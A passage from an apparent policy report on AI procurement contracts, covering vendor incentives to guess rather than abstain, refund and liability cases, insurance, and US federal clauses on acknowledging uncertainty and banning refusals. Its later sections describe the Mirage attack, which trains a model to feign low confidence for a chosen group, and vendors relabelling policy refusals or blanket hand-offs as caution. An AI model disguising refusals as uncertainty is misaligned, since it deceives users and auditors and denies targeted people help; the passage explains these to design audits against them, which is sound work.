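A small service credit can leave a vendor better off guessing than abstaining. Suppose the vendor earns $1 per answer and nothing for a hand-off, and must credit the buyer 10% of its fees if it misses a service level. The more cautious of the two earlier vendors answered 8,500 questions, so it would earn $8,500. If it lowered its threshold and answered all 10,000, it would keep $9,000 after the credit. The credit would have to exceed 15% to make guessing less profitable, and even then the buyer would need other remedies for repeated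 failures.

Re-performance means that the vendor does the work again. The vendor could restore the earlier version of the assistant and rerun every question asked since the change. Comparing the results with the logs would show which caseworkers had received answers that the restored version would have withheld. If one of them had told the client with the driveway that her rent was exempt, the office could correct her benefits before the overpayment grew, which may help her and the office more than a credit would.

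A buyer can most easily claim a refund when the contract ties a particular payment to quality. In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that enforces welfare rules. An academic later found that Deloitte's report cited works that didn't exist, and Fortune (2025) wrote that it also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged that generative AI tools had probably contributed to the errors.

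Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) wrote to Deloitte demanding repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment depended on a report that met "professional quality standards". The department did not put a figure on any harm the errors had caused. Deloitte corrected the report, stood by its findings and repaid the money. According to CFO Dive, the contract was originally worth about A$440,000, so the department recovered roughly 22% of that.

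This was a consulting contract, and no court ruled on it. Deloitte had also admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, which strengthened the department's position. Still, a buyer of an AI system can copy the payment condition and make it more precise by replacing "professional quality standards" with the results of a test. Without such a condition, a refund is less certain. When Fortune reported fabricated research in another Deloitte report for a government in Canada, there was no public information about a refund.

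Terminating the contract stops future losses but doesn't compensate the buyer for past ones. OpenAI's May 2025 commercial agreement let a customer terminate if OpenAI failed to fix a material breach within 30 days. A customer whose agreement ended for most other reasons still owed any unpaid minimum commitment. The office should therefore define a lapse in abstention, such as missing the same service level in two quarters out of four, as a material breach. Anthropic's customers can terminate at any time, but Anthropic can also terminate on 30 days' notice, so a buyer can't rely on a promise about abstention for longer than that unless it negotiates a fixed term.

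### When somebody relies on a wrong answer

The buyer may also have to compensate people who relied on the assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not.

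Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The sum is tiny and a small-claims decision has limited weight elsewhere, especially for a public office, which may face different liability rules. But the reasoning fits badly with vendors' standard terms. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, whereas Anthropic requires its customers to warn users to check factual claims independently. A company in Air Canada's position could owe its customer money and have no claim against its supplier,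 because suppliers' cover for third-party claims is mostly limited to intellectual property. The case didn't involve the chatbot's supplier, so it doesn't settle how the two companies would divide the loss.

Records also helped decide the case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, while Air Canada didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. To recover money from a vendor, a buyer will need equally good evidence of what the assistant answered and which version was running.

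### Insurance for underperformance

Some insurers now cover what a vendor owes a customer when its AI system misses a guaranteed performance target. Munich Re's *aiSure* programme, which dates from 2018, offers this cover. Mosaic works with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million of it, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Before agreeing to a target, the insurer examines past data on the model's predictions and the actual outcomes.

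This form of cover benefits the customer only if the vendor has first given a guarantee, and the guarantee has to set the right targets. One of Mosaic's examples is a guarantee that a tool will identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. A tool could meet that target by flagging every transaction, so a guarantee for the benefits office's assistant should cover all three service levels. The quarterly audits could supply the data an insurer wants.

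Insurance makes a clawback easier to collect but may weaken it as a deterrent. If the insurer reimburses the whole amount, guessing no longer costs the vendor anything. A deductible (the part of each loss that the vendor pays itself) or premiums that rise after claims would preserve some of the vendor's incentive not to guess.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions and found eight products whose public materials claim to cover hallucination. The study relied mostly on public descriptions rather than signed policies, so fewer than eight may well pay a particular claim. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Many older policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns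 brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

Buyers can also insure themselves. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy for US businesses that use AI agents. The policy covers events including inaccurate outputs and model drift, a gradual change in a model's performance. A county would probably need a different policy. It should also ask to read the wording of any cover its vendor relies on.

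### How much should a vendor promise?

Vendors have good reasons to promise little. A model developer doesn't choose the county's rulebook or see its questions in advance, and a fee of a few cents can't cover the loss from a wrong benefits decision. Munich Re, which sells insurance for this risk, states that technical measures can't fully prevent underperformance and that a performance warranty puts a liability on the vendor's balance sheet.

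A failure at one model developer could also produce claims from many companies at once, as Leung and colleagues point out. An insurer can usually cover many customers because they don't all suffer losses at the same time, but a developer that gave every customer a generous warranty could owe money to all of them after one bad update.

This argument is strong against unlimited liability for wrong answers but weaker against a warranty on abstention. The vendor can test the assistant on the county's rulebook before signing, and it controls the threshold and the timing of most changes. Separate rates for answerable and unanswerable questions protect the vendor when the mix of questions changes. If the contract limited the deduction to a share of the fee, the vendor would also know its largest possible loss in advance.

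The office could, for example, withhold 25% of each quarter's fees until it finishes the audit. On $10,000 of fees, that would cover the $2,400 deduction for the vendor with 800 wrong answers, and the vendor could never lose more than $2,500. The office would still bear the larger losses from any serious mistake, but it wouldn't have to sue to recover the deduction.

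## What do US federal contracts now say about acknowledging uncertainty?

Vendors' standard terms don't include a warranty on abstention, so the benefits office had to write its own. US federal agencies have had text to start from since July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order restricts agencies to large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that models must answer factual questions truthfully and "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory." The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

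### What the order requires of a model

A model can acknowledge uncertainty without abstaining. If the assistant tells the caseworker that the rulebook doesn't mention driveways but the money probably counts, it has met the order's wording, even though the office would rather it had left out the guess.

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also depends on what reliable information exists, whereas abstention depends on the system's own grounds for an answer. If an obituary gives someone's birthday, reliable information about it is complete, but a model trained on the obituary only once may still be guessing. A wrong guess would violate the order's truthfulness requirement, but a correct guess would violate neither that requirement nor the duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

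The driveway question is harder to classify. The rulebook has no answer but the state agency does, so a vendor could argue that reliable information existed. The office would reply that "information" means the documents the assistant may use. A contract can settle this in one line by naming those documents.

The order sets no limit on over-abstention either. A model that ended every answer with a warning would comply, even though caseworkers would soon stop reading the warnings.

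### What agencies must put in their contracts

An executive order binds agencies, so vendors take on the duty only through a contract. In memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to arrange this. Every later solicitation or order for a language model must include contractual requirements on both principles. Where practicable, agencies should also add these requirements to existing contracts before using an option to extend them. The memo covers executive departments, military departments and independent agencies. It doesn't apply to national security systems or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration, and agencies need not apply it to models they get under a free, open-source licence.

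Agencies must ask each vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. None of these has to show what the model does when it lacks an answer, so an agency could collect all four and still not know how often the model guesses. Model cards often list benchmark scores, but Kalai and colleagues found that few influential benchmarks give any credit for "I don't know".

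A second list, which agencies may use if they need more, is much closer to what a buyer would want to know about abstention. It includes:

- the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
- what the developer did in training to keep outputs factual and grounded
- scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones
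- the filters, instructions and extra training that an integrator has added to somebody else's model

An agency can also use the disclosures to score bids, as long as the solicitation includes them as evaluation factors. And it can weigh the two principles separately. For example, the Office of Management and Budget says truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

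M-26-04 complements an earlier memo on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025. Citing that memo, the Office of Management and Budget suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features to a model. These disclosures could help protect abstention, since Thakur and colleagues found that models abstained less when given extra rounds of searching, a change that looks like an improvement.

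The memo's instruction on payment covers only the two lists of disclosures, which agencies "should" label as material to eligibility and payment. Read literally, this means a vendor that withholds its model card has failed a material requirement, but a vendor whose model guesses has not, unless the agency extends the label to the principles themselves. The label also supports termination only when a vendor refuses to correct a problem, so one confident wrong answer wouldn't be enough.

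M-26-04 lapses on December 11, 2027 unless the budget director extends it. If it lapses, the executive order would remain in force and clauses in signed contracts would presumably continue, but agencies would lose their detailed instructions for writing new clauses.

### How GSA's wording changed

The memo leaves the contract language to agencies. GSA's version matters to other agencies because they buy through GSA's contracts. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that GSA intended the June draft for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule.

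In its March 2026 draft of clause 552.239-7001, GSA copied the order's words on uncertainty almost exactly, changing "shall" to "must". But the contractor would promise only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system followed the principles. The neutrality principle named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma.

GSA published a second draft on June 17. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said it was asking for comments before acting because the issue was complex. According to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA added a cap on decommissioning liability and a requirement to give written notice and time to fix a problem before terminating for cause. The draft kept both principles but dropped the diversity example,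 as the law firm Venable noted in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

GSA announced the final version on September 28. It is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Under the sentence that replaced the principles, which Will quotes, the contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual prompts and to put accuracy, objectivity and scientific inquiry first. The sentence ends with the duty from the order, that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" when reliable information has gaps or contradictions.

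The change from "commercial" to "reasonable" efforts probably makes little difference, since both standards concern the contractor's efforts rather than the model's output. The second "must" could matter more. A vendor would read the sentence as a single duty, qualified throughout by "reasonable efforts". An agency could argue that the second "must" creates a separate duty without that qualifier, so that every confident answer to an uncertain question is a breach. The grammar slightly supports the agency's reading, but it also requires the contractor, rather than the model, to acknowledge uncertainty, which can't be what GSA meant. A court might well prefer the vendor's reading, because no vendor can guarantee every reply.

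GSA also removed the word "truthful" from this sentence, though truthfulness is still one of the things the government may test.

### The Energy Department's different choice

The Department of Energy's acquisition letter of May 8, 2026 implements the same memo with its own clause, *Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles (APR 2026)*. The letter's definitions include the duty to acknowledge uncertainty, but the clause that contractors sign leaves it out and defines truth-seeking to mean that the system is "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations."

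| | Executive order | GSA, March draft | GSA, final clause | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "shall" | "commercial efforts" | "reasonable efforts" | "will design, configure, operate, and maintain" |
| Factual answers | "truthful" | "truthful" | "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" | "factual, grounded, and accurate" |
| Gaps in the information | "shall acknowledge uncertainty" | "must acknowledge uncertainty" | "must acknowledge uncertainty" | "documented limitations" |
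| Ideological neutrality | Included | Included | Mostly removed | Included |

Documented limitations are a poor substitute for acknowledging uncertainty in the reply. A vendor can warn once, in a manual, that the system performs worse on unusual kinds of income, but the caseworker with the driveway question needs that warning when the system answers.

Another part of the clause comes closer to protecting her, because it bars the contractor from designing or configuring the system in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability or authority." A vendor that trained its model to flag doubtful answers and then hid the flags from users would seem to break this rule. A vendor whose assistant states a guess in the same tone as a rule from page 40 arguably breaks it too, although the vendor could point to a line at the bottom of the screen telling users to check every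 answer.

The Energy Department also narrowed one of the memo's tests. The Office of Management and Budget suggested comparing responses to ambiguous and straightforward questions to measure bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. Such a test could have shown whether a model acknowledges uncertainty, but the department's clause requires contractors to keep results only for tests of "ideological neutrality". Contractors must still document accuracy and reliability benchmarks in areas relevant to the government's use.

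GSA and the Energy Department started from the same two principles. GSA kept the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and cut most of the language on ideology, while the Energy Department kept neutrality and left the uncertainty duty out of its clause.

### Which contracts the clauses cover

GSA's final clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, agent or similar product in which the model is a material feature and which handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This includes document and productivity tools but not AI that contractors use only internally. The clause has been mandatory for new contracts since October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to include it in the November 6 update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts that agencies order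 from.

The final text also drops the June draft's four supply-chain roles. The prime contractor is responsible for implementing the clause, and its subcontractors take on the duties if they work on the model and handle government data. The benefits office could also encounter the clause, because GSA opens some of its technology contracts to local governments and the March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA.

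The Energy Department's letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, including those by the National Nuclear Security Administration. It exempts the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories, because the department hasn't worked out how to apply the principles to research. Ordinary office software with some AI features is also generally exempt. Where the clause applies, it extends to subcontractors at every tier, so a model developer that sells to an integrator would have to accept it too.

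### The enforcement tools

| Tool | GSA, March draft | GSA, final clause | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Government benchmarks at any time, with no duty to disclose them | Automated government assessments, including of truthfulness | Yearly re-verification by the contractor |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying one | Within 7 days | In advance, if a material change is likely to affect factuality |
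| Access to a new model before the old one goes | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one, with reasonable efforts | Access for testing | None |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves the problem | At any time | For specific functions, after a failure to cure |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Up to 25% of the affected order | None |

The government's right to run its own tests is the most useful of these for abstention. It covers bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency can add canary questions without amending the clause. Under the March draft, the test questions counted as government data, which the agency never had to reveal. That would have kept the canaries secret, but a contractor that failed would have had little idea what to fix. The law firm PilieroMazza reports that the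 June draft required the government to disclose enough for the contractor to correct a fault. An agency can do this by showing the contractor the canaries it failed and writing new ones for the retest.

Notice of harmful changes is weaker because it relies on the vendor's own measurements. In the March draft, the seven days started when the contractor identified a change that made outputs less truthful. Replacing gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini, for example, would have slightly raised accuracy on SimpleQA but nearly tripled wrong answers. A vendor that tracked only accuracy would have had nothing to report. Contractors must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of GSA's final clause, but the vendor is the first to judge whether a violation is material.

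The Energy Department's clause provides for advance notice, which is more helpful than notice afterwards, but it doesn't give the buyer access to the new model. An Energy Department contract could add the access and buyer-run tests from GSA's clause, which Law Zava recommends copying.

On a $200,000 order, GSA could recover at most $50,000 in decommissioning costs (the cost of shutting the system down and removing it). GSA can claim this money only after terminating the contract for cause, and it doesn't compensate anyone for wrong answers.

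The Energy Department can enforce the principles more directly because its clause makes compliance a condition of accepting and paying for deliverables. If a contractor doesn't fix a material failure within the time allowed, the department can withhold payment for the affected deliverables and record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluations, which may affect its chances of winning other federal work. If the government reports repeated or systemic inaccurate answers, the contractor must also take reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost.

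### Would the duty hold up in a dispute?

Suppose a federal office buys an assistant under GSA's final clause and sends it 153 canaries, and the assistant answers 92 of them without any sign of doubt. The office can suspend the assistant that day, because the clause lets the government stop using a model at any time. The vendor loses income immediately if the office pays per answer, but under a flat annual fee the office may still owe the money.

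Terminating for cause is harder. The office has to show that the contractor failed to make reasonable efforts, and the contractor can produce its instructions to the model, which tell it to say so when the search finds nothing relevant. In tests by Foo and colleagues, GPT-4o still answered most questions under an instruction much like that one. The contractor tried something sensible that didn't work well, which may still count as "reasonable efforts".

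The office's position improves if it sends the vendor the results and tests again. In the same tests, telling the model to rely strictly on the documents raised abstention by about half. A vendor that knows about the problem and ignores such a simple fix will struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable. It may also have refused to take corrective action, and the Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to be able to terminate for default when a vendor does that.

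A number in the contract would make this much easier, but the executive order, M-26-04, the March draft and the Energy Department's clause contain no abstention metric or threshold. Will's account of GSA's final clause mentions none, and the sentence on uncertainty doesn't contain one.

In its letter, the Energy Department does tell contracting officers to put "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in solicitations. An accuracy threshold alone would reward guessing, but "performance" is broad enough to cover the benefits office's three service levels. An officer who wrote those levels into the statement of work would have both the numbers the clause lacks and the department's power to withhold payment.

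GSA's customers can probably do something similar. Under the March draft, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise several paragraphs of the clause for a particular order, but not the paragraph on truth-seeking. An agency using that draft would have had to put its thresholds elsewhere in the order.

### What the critics objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, including to the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked for a phased timetable. Anyone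 can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer may have no relationship with the contractor that uses it and no reason to sign anything.

Civil-liberties objections concern the terms that accompany the uncertainty duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two digital-rights groups, joined a letter that named the unbiased AI principles as a key concern. After GSA issued the final clause, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that testing models for bias is hard to criticise. She worried about the government's right, in the same sentence of the clause, to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because nobody can be sure what that means and officials might use it to reject vendors whose outputs they dislike.

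Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the principles. She said the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually." She noted that GSA was limited in what it could remove because the executive order still applies. The final clause therefore still lets the government ask for documents and testing methods tied to the unbiased AI principles, although it no longer lists those principles.

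Some political risk remains even with the label removed. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that an administration with an agenda could interpret even the new sentence on accuracy and uncertainty broadly. An official could call the evidence on a settled scientific question "contradictory" and demand that a model hedge, or treat a disputed question as settled and object when it does hedge. Anex-Ries still thought the final version left less room for broad interpretation than the earlier drafts.

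The objection is a good reason to separate the two duties, but a weak argument against the uncertainty duty itself. Two policy officers can check in an afternoon whether a rulebook covers driveway income, but not whether an answer favours an ideology. If a contract defined uncertainty by reference to listed documents, an official would have little room to use the duty to enforce political preferences. That definition wouldn't work for a general-purpose chatbot that answers questions about anything, so the objection remains serious for those systems.

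The government justifies the rules on grounds of reliability as well as ideology. The Office of Management and Budget wants federal models to produce "reliable outputs free from harmful ideological biases or social agendas." A GSA spokesperson told Will that the final changes would cut duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' obligations and make the clause more workable for commercial sellers. GSA hasn't given dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments.

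## Can a contract ban unwanted refusals without banning "I don't know"?

GSA's March draft required AI systems to acknowledge uncertainty. It also provided that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or of a firm supplying the AI. An agency can have good reasons to want the second rule. A fraud investigator, for example, has little use for an assistant that won't discuss forged pay slips. But a policy refusal and an honest "I don't know" both leave the user without an answer, and a loosely worded ban can cover both.

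### Is a confidence threshold a "discretionary policy"?

The draft never defined "discretionary policies", and the law firm Ward & Berry's commentary *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* called the meaning unclear. If an integrator set its assistant's confidence threshold at 80%, a strict contracting officer could call that a discretionary policy, because no law requires it and a rival selling the same model might choose 60%.

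The draft did say that the ban didn't require retraining the model or changing its weights (its parameters). That exception wouldn't help the integrator, because a threshold is a setting outside the model. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn, read the ban as affecting filters and guardrails that act while the model is running, in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A confidence filter fits that description.

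The vendor's best reply is that its assistant declined for lack of evidence, and that the threshold only sets how much evidence is enough. It could add that the same clause required systems to acknowledge uncertainty, and that courts try to read the parts of a contract as consistent. But a hedged answer satisfies both requirements without any abstention, because it produces an output and acknowledges the doubt. That made it the safest response under the draft. The ban was also absolute, whereas contractors owed only "commercial efforts" on uncertainty, so a vendor torn between the two would have leaned towards answering.

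A more literal defence also fails. The draft defined data outputs to include "responses", so a system that replies "I don't know" has produced a data output. But a system that replies "I can't help with that" has produced one too, so on this reading the ban would forbid almost nothing.

Whether the ban applies probably depends on who chose the threshold, because the ban covered only the policies of the contractor and its suppliers. If the agency sets 80% from its own estimate of the harm mistakes cause, the threshold is the agency's policy and the ban doesn't apply. The draft let the two sides revise the paragraph containing the ban for a particular order, so they could have put this in writing. If the vendor sets 99% on its own to avoid complaints, it seems fair to call that a discretionary policy.

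The retraining exception would have protected any reluctance that the developer had trained into the model, whether from doubt or on principle, but not a filter that the integrator had added and could easily adjust. As a side effect, buyers would have lost the kind of abstention they can control best.

### What happened to the ban

The ban lasted about three months. Jenner & Block reported that GSA's June draft dropped it, along with the government's licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The new licence covered only the purposes set out in the contract or order. The June draft would also have made the uncertainty duty stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance instead of making efforts to comply. Jenner & Block still advised contractors to document cases in which their models declined government-relevant questions, as evidence of technical constraints.

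Will's detailed account of the final clause mentions no ban on refusals, so the ban probably hasn't returned. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final clause does override conflicting vendor policies. The clause also contains a mild duty to answer. The March version required a system to be truthful "in responding to" factual questions, while the final one requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts to configure the model "to respond to" them.

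An agency could cite that change against a model that refuses to answer a factual question on policy grounds. "I don't know" should still be allowed, since it is a response and the same sentence requires the contractor to acknowledge uncertainty.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a note by the law firm Burr & Forman, linked the March licence to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion. Anthropic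 rejected such a term on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and GSA released its draft on March 6.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. The department defends the supply-risk designation as lawful and necessary for national security. Anthropic calls it illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer also argued at the hearing that the government had to try less intrusive measures first, and that it can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

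The courts have split, partly because Hegseth made two designations under different statutes. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) notes that a federal court in California provisionally blocked one in March and that a judge ruled for the company again in August. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk. By mid-October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026).

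The dispute is about which uses a vendor may forbid. A buyer on either side can still want its assistant to say so when the rulebook doesn't answer a question, such as one about driveways.

### When a vendor fakes uncertainty

If a contract bans refusals but exempts abstention, a vendor can present an unwelcome refusal as doubt. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build this into a model. In its example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants, but rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention. The lender's model instead returns "uncertain" for them, which sends them to a long manual review that many will abandon.

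Their attack, Mirage, trains a model normally on most cases but teaches it to state low confidence for a chosen group. For that group, the training target for the correct answer's probability is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the correct answer slightly ahead of the others. With two possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target is 60%. In the loan experiment, the model was still right about 94% of the time on the targeted applicants. At a confidence threshold of 80%, a system that hit its 60% target would decline all of them.

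A calibration test can detect this, but an accuracy test can't, because the model still picks the right answers. If a model states 60% confidence on 100 cases, about 60 should be right, and if 94 are right, something has pushed its confidence down. The auditor takes a reference set of cases with known answers, sorts the model's answers into bins by stated confidence, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The table shows four of the five experiments. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

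| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with credit scores below 600 seeking home-improvement loans | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 |
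| Type of object in a picture | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 |

The average hardly moved in the loan experiment because the group was so small. But the gap was 11 points in the bin the attack targeted, so the audit sets a limit for every bin.

A dishonest vendor could still send the auditor invented confidence figures. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor first commits to a model, which fixes the model without revealing it. The vendor then proves that this model produced each answer and confidence figure on the reference set, and that the totals in each bin are correct. The auditor learns whether every bin passed but nothing about the model's parameters.

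The method has several limits:

- The reference set has to include the targeted group. When the researchers removed more and more of those cases, detection got worse on every dataset.
- Models can be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate and not proof of bad intent.
- A weaker version of the attack, with a higher $\varepsilon$, is harder to detect, although it also separates the targeted group less cleanly.
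- The proofs are slow for large models. Checking 1,000 loan cases would take about seven minutes at the reported speed, but 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

The photograph model was a ResNet-50, which is much smaller than a modern language model, so this proof is probably impractical for the benefits office's assistant. The office could more cheaply require the vendor to log each withheld answer with the assistant's confidence in it, and have policy officers check a sample. If the withheld answers about one group are nearly always right, the office should ask why the assistant withheld them. Unlike the cryptographic proof, this check relies on the vendor to keep honest logs.

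In the paper's example, the culprit is the institution that runs the service. If the benefits office itself wanted to discourage some clients, its contract with the vendor wouldn't stop it, so an outside auditor would be needed.

### Writing the ban

A contract can ban policy refusals and still allow abstention if it defines the two separately. For the benefits office, the clause could read: "The assistant must not decline a lawful request because of a policy that is not listed in Annex A. Declining because the rulebook does not support an answer at the agreed threshold is not a breach of this clause." The annex would list the vendor policies the office accepts, and the office would set the threshold.

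The definitions also need a practical test. The simplest is to add a page with the missing information to the material the assistant searches, then ask again. If the search finds the page and the assistant still declines, a policy is more likely to be the cause than missing information.

The office's log already records why the assistant gave no answer, and that entry should be a reason code, a short label from a fixed list. The March draft came fairly close to requiring one. It wanted systems to summarise their intermediate steps, explain why they had routed a question to a particular model, and link to the sources they used. It didn't ask why a system had declined. A code is useful only if the log contains evidence for it, as in this list for the office:

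| Code | Evidence in the log | Who acts | Treatment in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant passage | Searches run and passages found | Office, by adding a page | Over-abstention only if the rulebook had the answer |
| Conflicting passages | Both passages | Policy unit, by choosing one | Allowed if the conflict is real |
| Missing detail | The detail requested | Caseworker | Allowed if the answer depends on it |
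| Below threshold | Withheld answer and its confidence | Vendor | Counts towards the over-abstention limit if the rulebook had the answer |
| Policy | Number of the rule in Annex A | Owner of the rule | Breach if the rule isn't listed |
| Technical fault | Error record | Vendor | Counts as downtime |

A vendor with a cap on policy refusals has a reason to label them "below threshold" instead. Separate limits on policy refusals and over-abstention make this less attractive, because a relabelled refusal of an answerable question still counts towards the over-abstention limit. The relabelling may also be visible in the log, because a question that the system blocked on policy grounds will have either no withheld answer or a confident one.

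Overall limits can still hide unequal treatment. Suppose a quarterly sample contains 320 answerable questions, 32 of them about seasonal farm workers. The assistant declines 10 of those 32, or 31%, and 14 of the other 288, or 5%. Its overall rate is 7.5%, within the office's 10% limit. The farm workers wait longer for help even if the cause is innocent, such as a search engine that handles irregular pay badly.

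The office should therefore break down abstention rates by group, which will require bigger samples. If the assistant had declined 4 of the 32 questions, the 95% interval for its true rate would run from about 4% to 29%, which is too wide to establish anything. A sample of 200 questions about each group of concern would be much more informative. The comparison should cover only answerable questions, because the rulebook may have more gaps for some groups than for others.

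Finally, every hand-off should end in a decision. The lender's trick works because "uncertain" applicants go into a process that wears them down. The contract and the office's own procedures should name who decides, give that person the authority to decide, and set a deadline, perhaps two working days. The office can then compare waiting times across groups as well as abstention rates.

### Three borderline cases

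A federal analyst asks a model whether two blurred photographs show the same man, and it replies that it can't tell. The blur may be the reason, or the vendor may forbid identifying faces. To find out, the analyst can try again with sharp photographs, or ask about two equally blurred pictures of a building. If the model compares buildings but won't compare faces even in sharp photographs, the cause is almost certainly a policy. The agency may still be unable to remove it. Ward & Berry point out that developers build safety mechanisms in during training, which makes them hard to separate out, and the integrator may have no access to the model, so it is better to run this test before signing.

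The office has agreed a 90% confidence threshold for questions about appeal deadlines, but after a complaint the vendor quietly raises it to 99%. The assistant now declines a question on which its confidence is 95%, and the refusal is logged as "below threshold". That code is accurate, but the clause protects abstention only at the agreed threshold. Refusals between 90% and 99% therefore follow an unlisted vendor policy, while those below 90% are still proper abstentions. The office can separate the two using the logged confidence, which it couldn't do from the code alone.

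Suppose the vendor configures the assistant to hand off every question about homeless clients, on the grounds that their cases are complicated. This is a policy refusal, because the rule depends on who the client is, not on what the rulebook covers. The assistant hands off even the question of which form to use. It is still a policy refusal even though each hand-off looks cautious and a policy officer may well give a better answer. A calibration check would miss it, because the assistant never produces an answer or a confidence figure for these clients, but the breakdown by group would show a hand-off rate of 100%. The office might still decide to keep the rule, but it would have to list it in Annex A and make sure that the policy unit has enough staff to answer within two days.

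## What do other public buyers ask vendors to disclose and promise?

The benefits office can copy some of these terms from documents published by the European Commission, the Australian government and a coalition of US local governments. None of the documents requires a system to decline when it lacks grounds for an answer. Most require accuracy but leave the level blank, and an accuracy requirement alone can reward guessing. Some have stronger terms on testing and remedies, and a buyer can add abstention to those without much redrafting.

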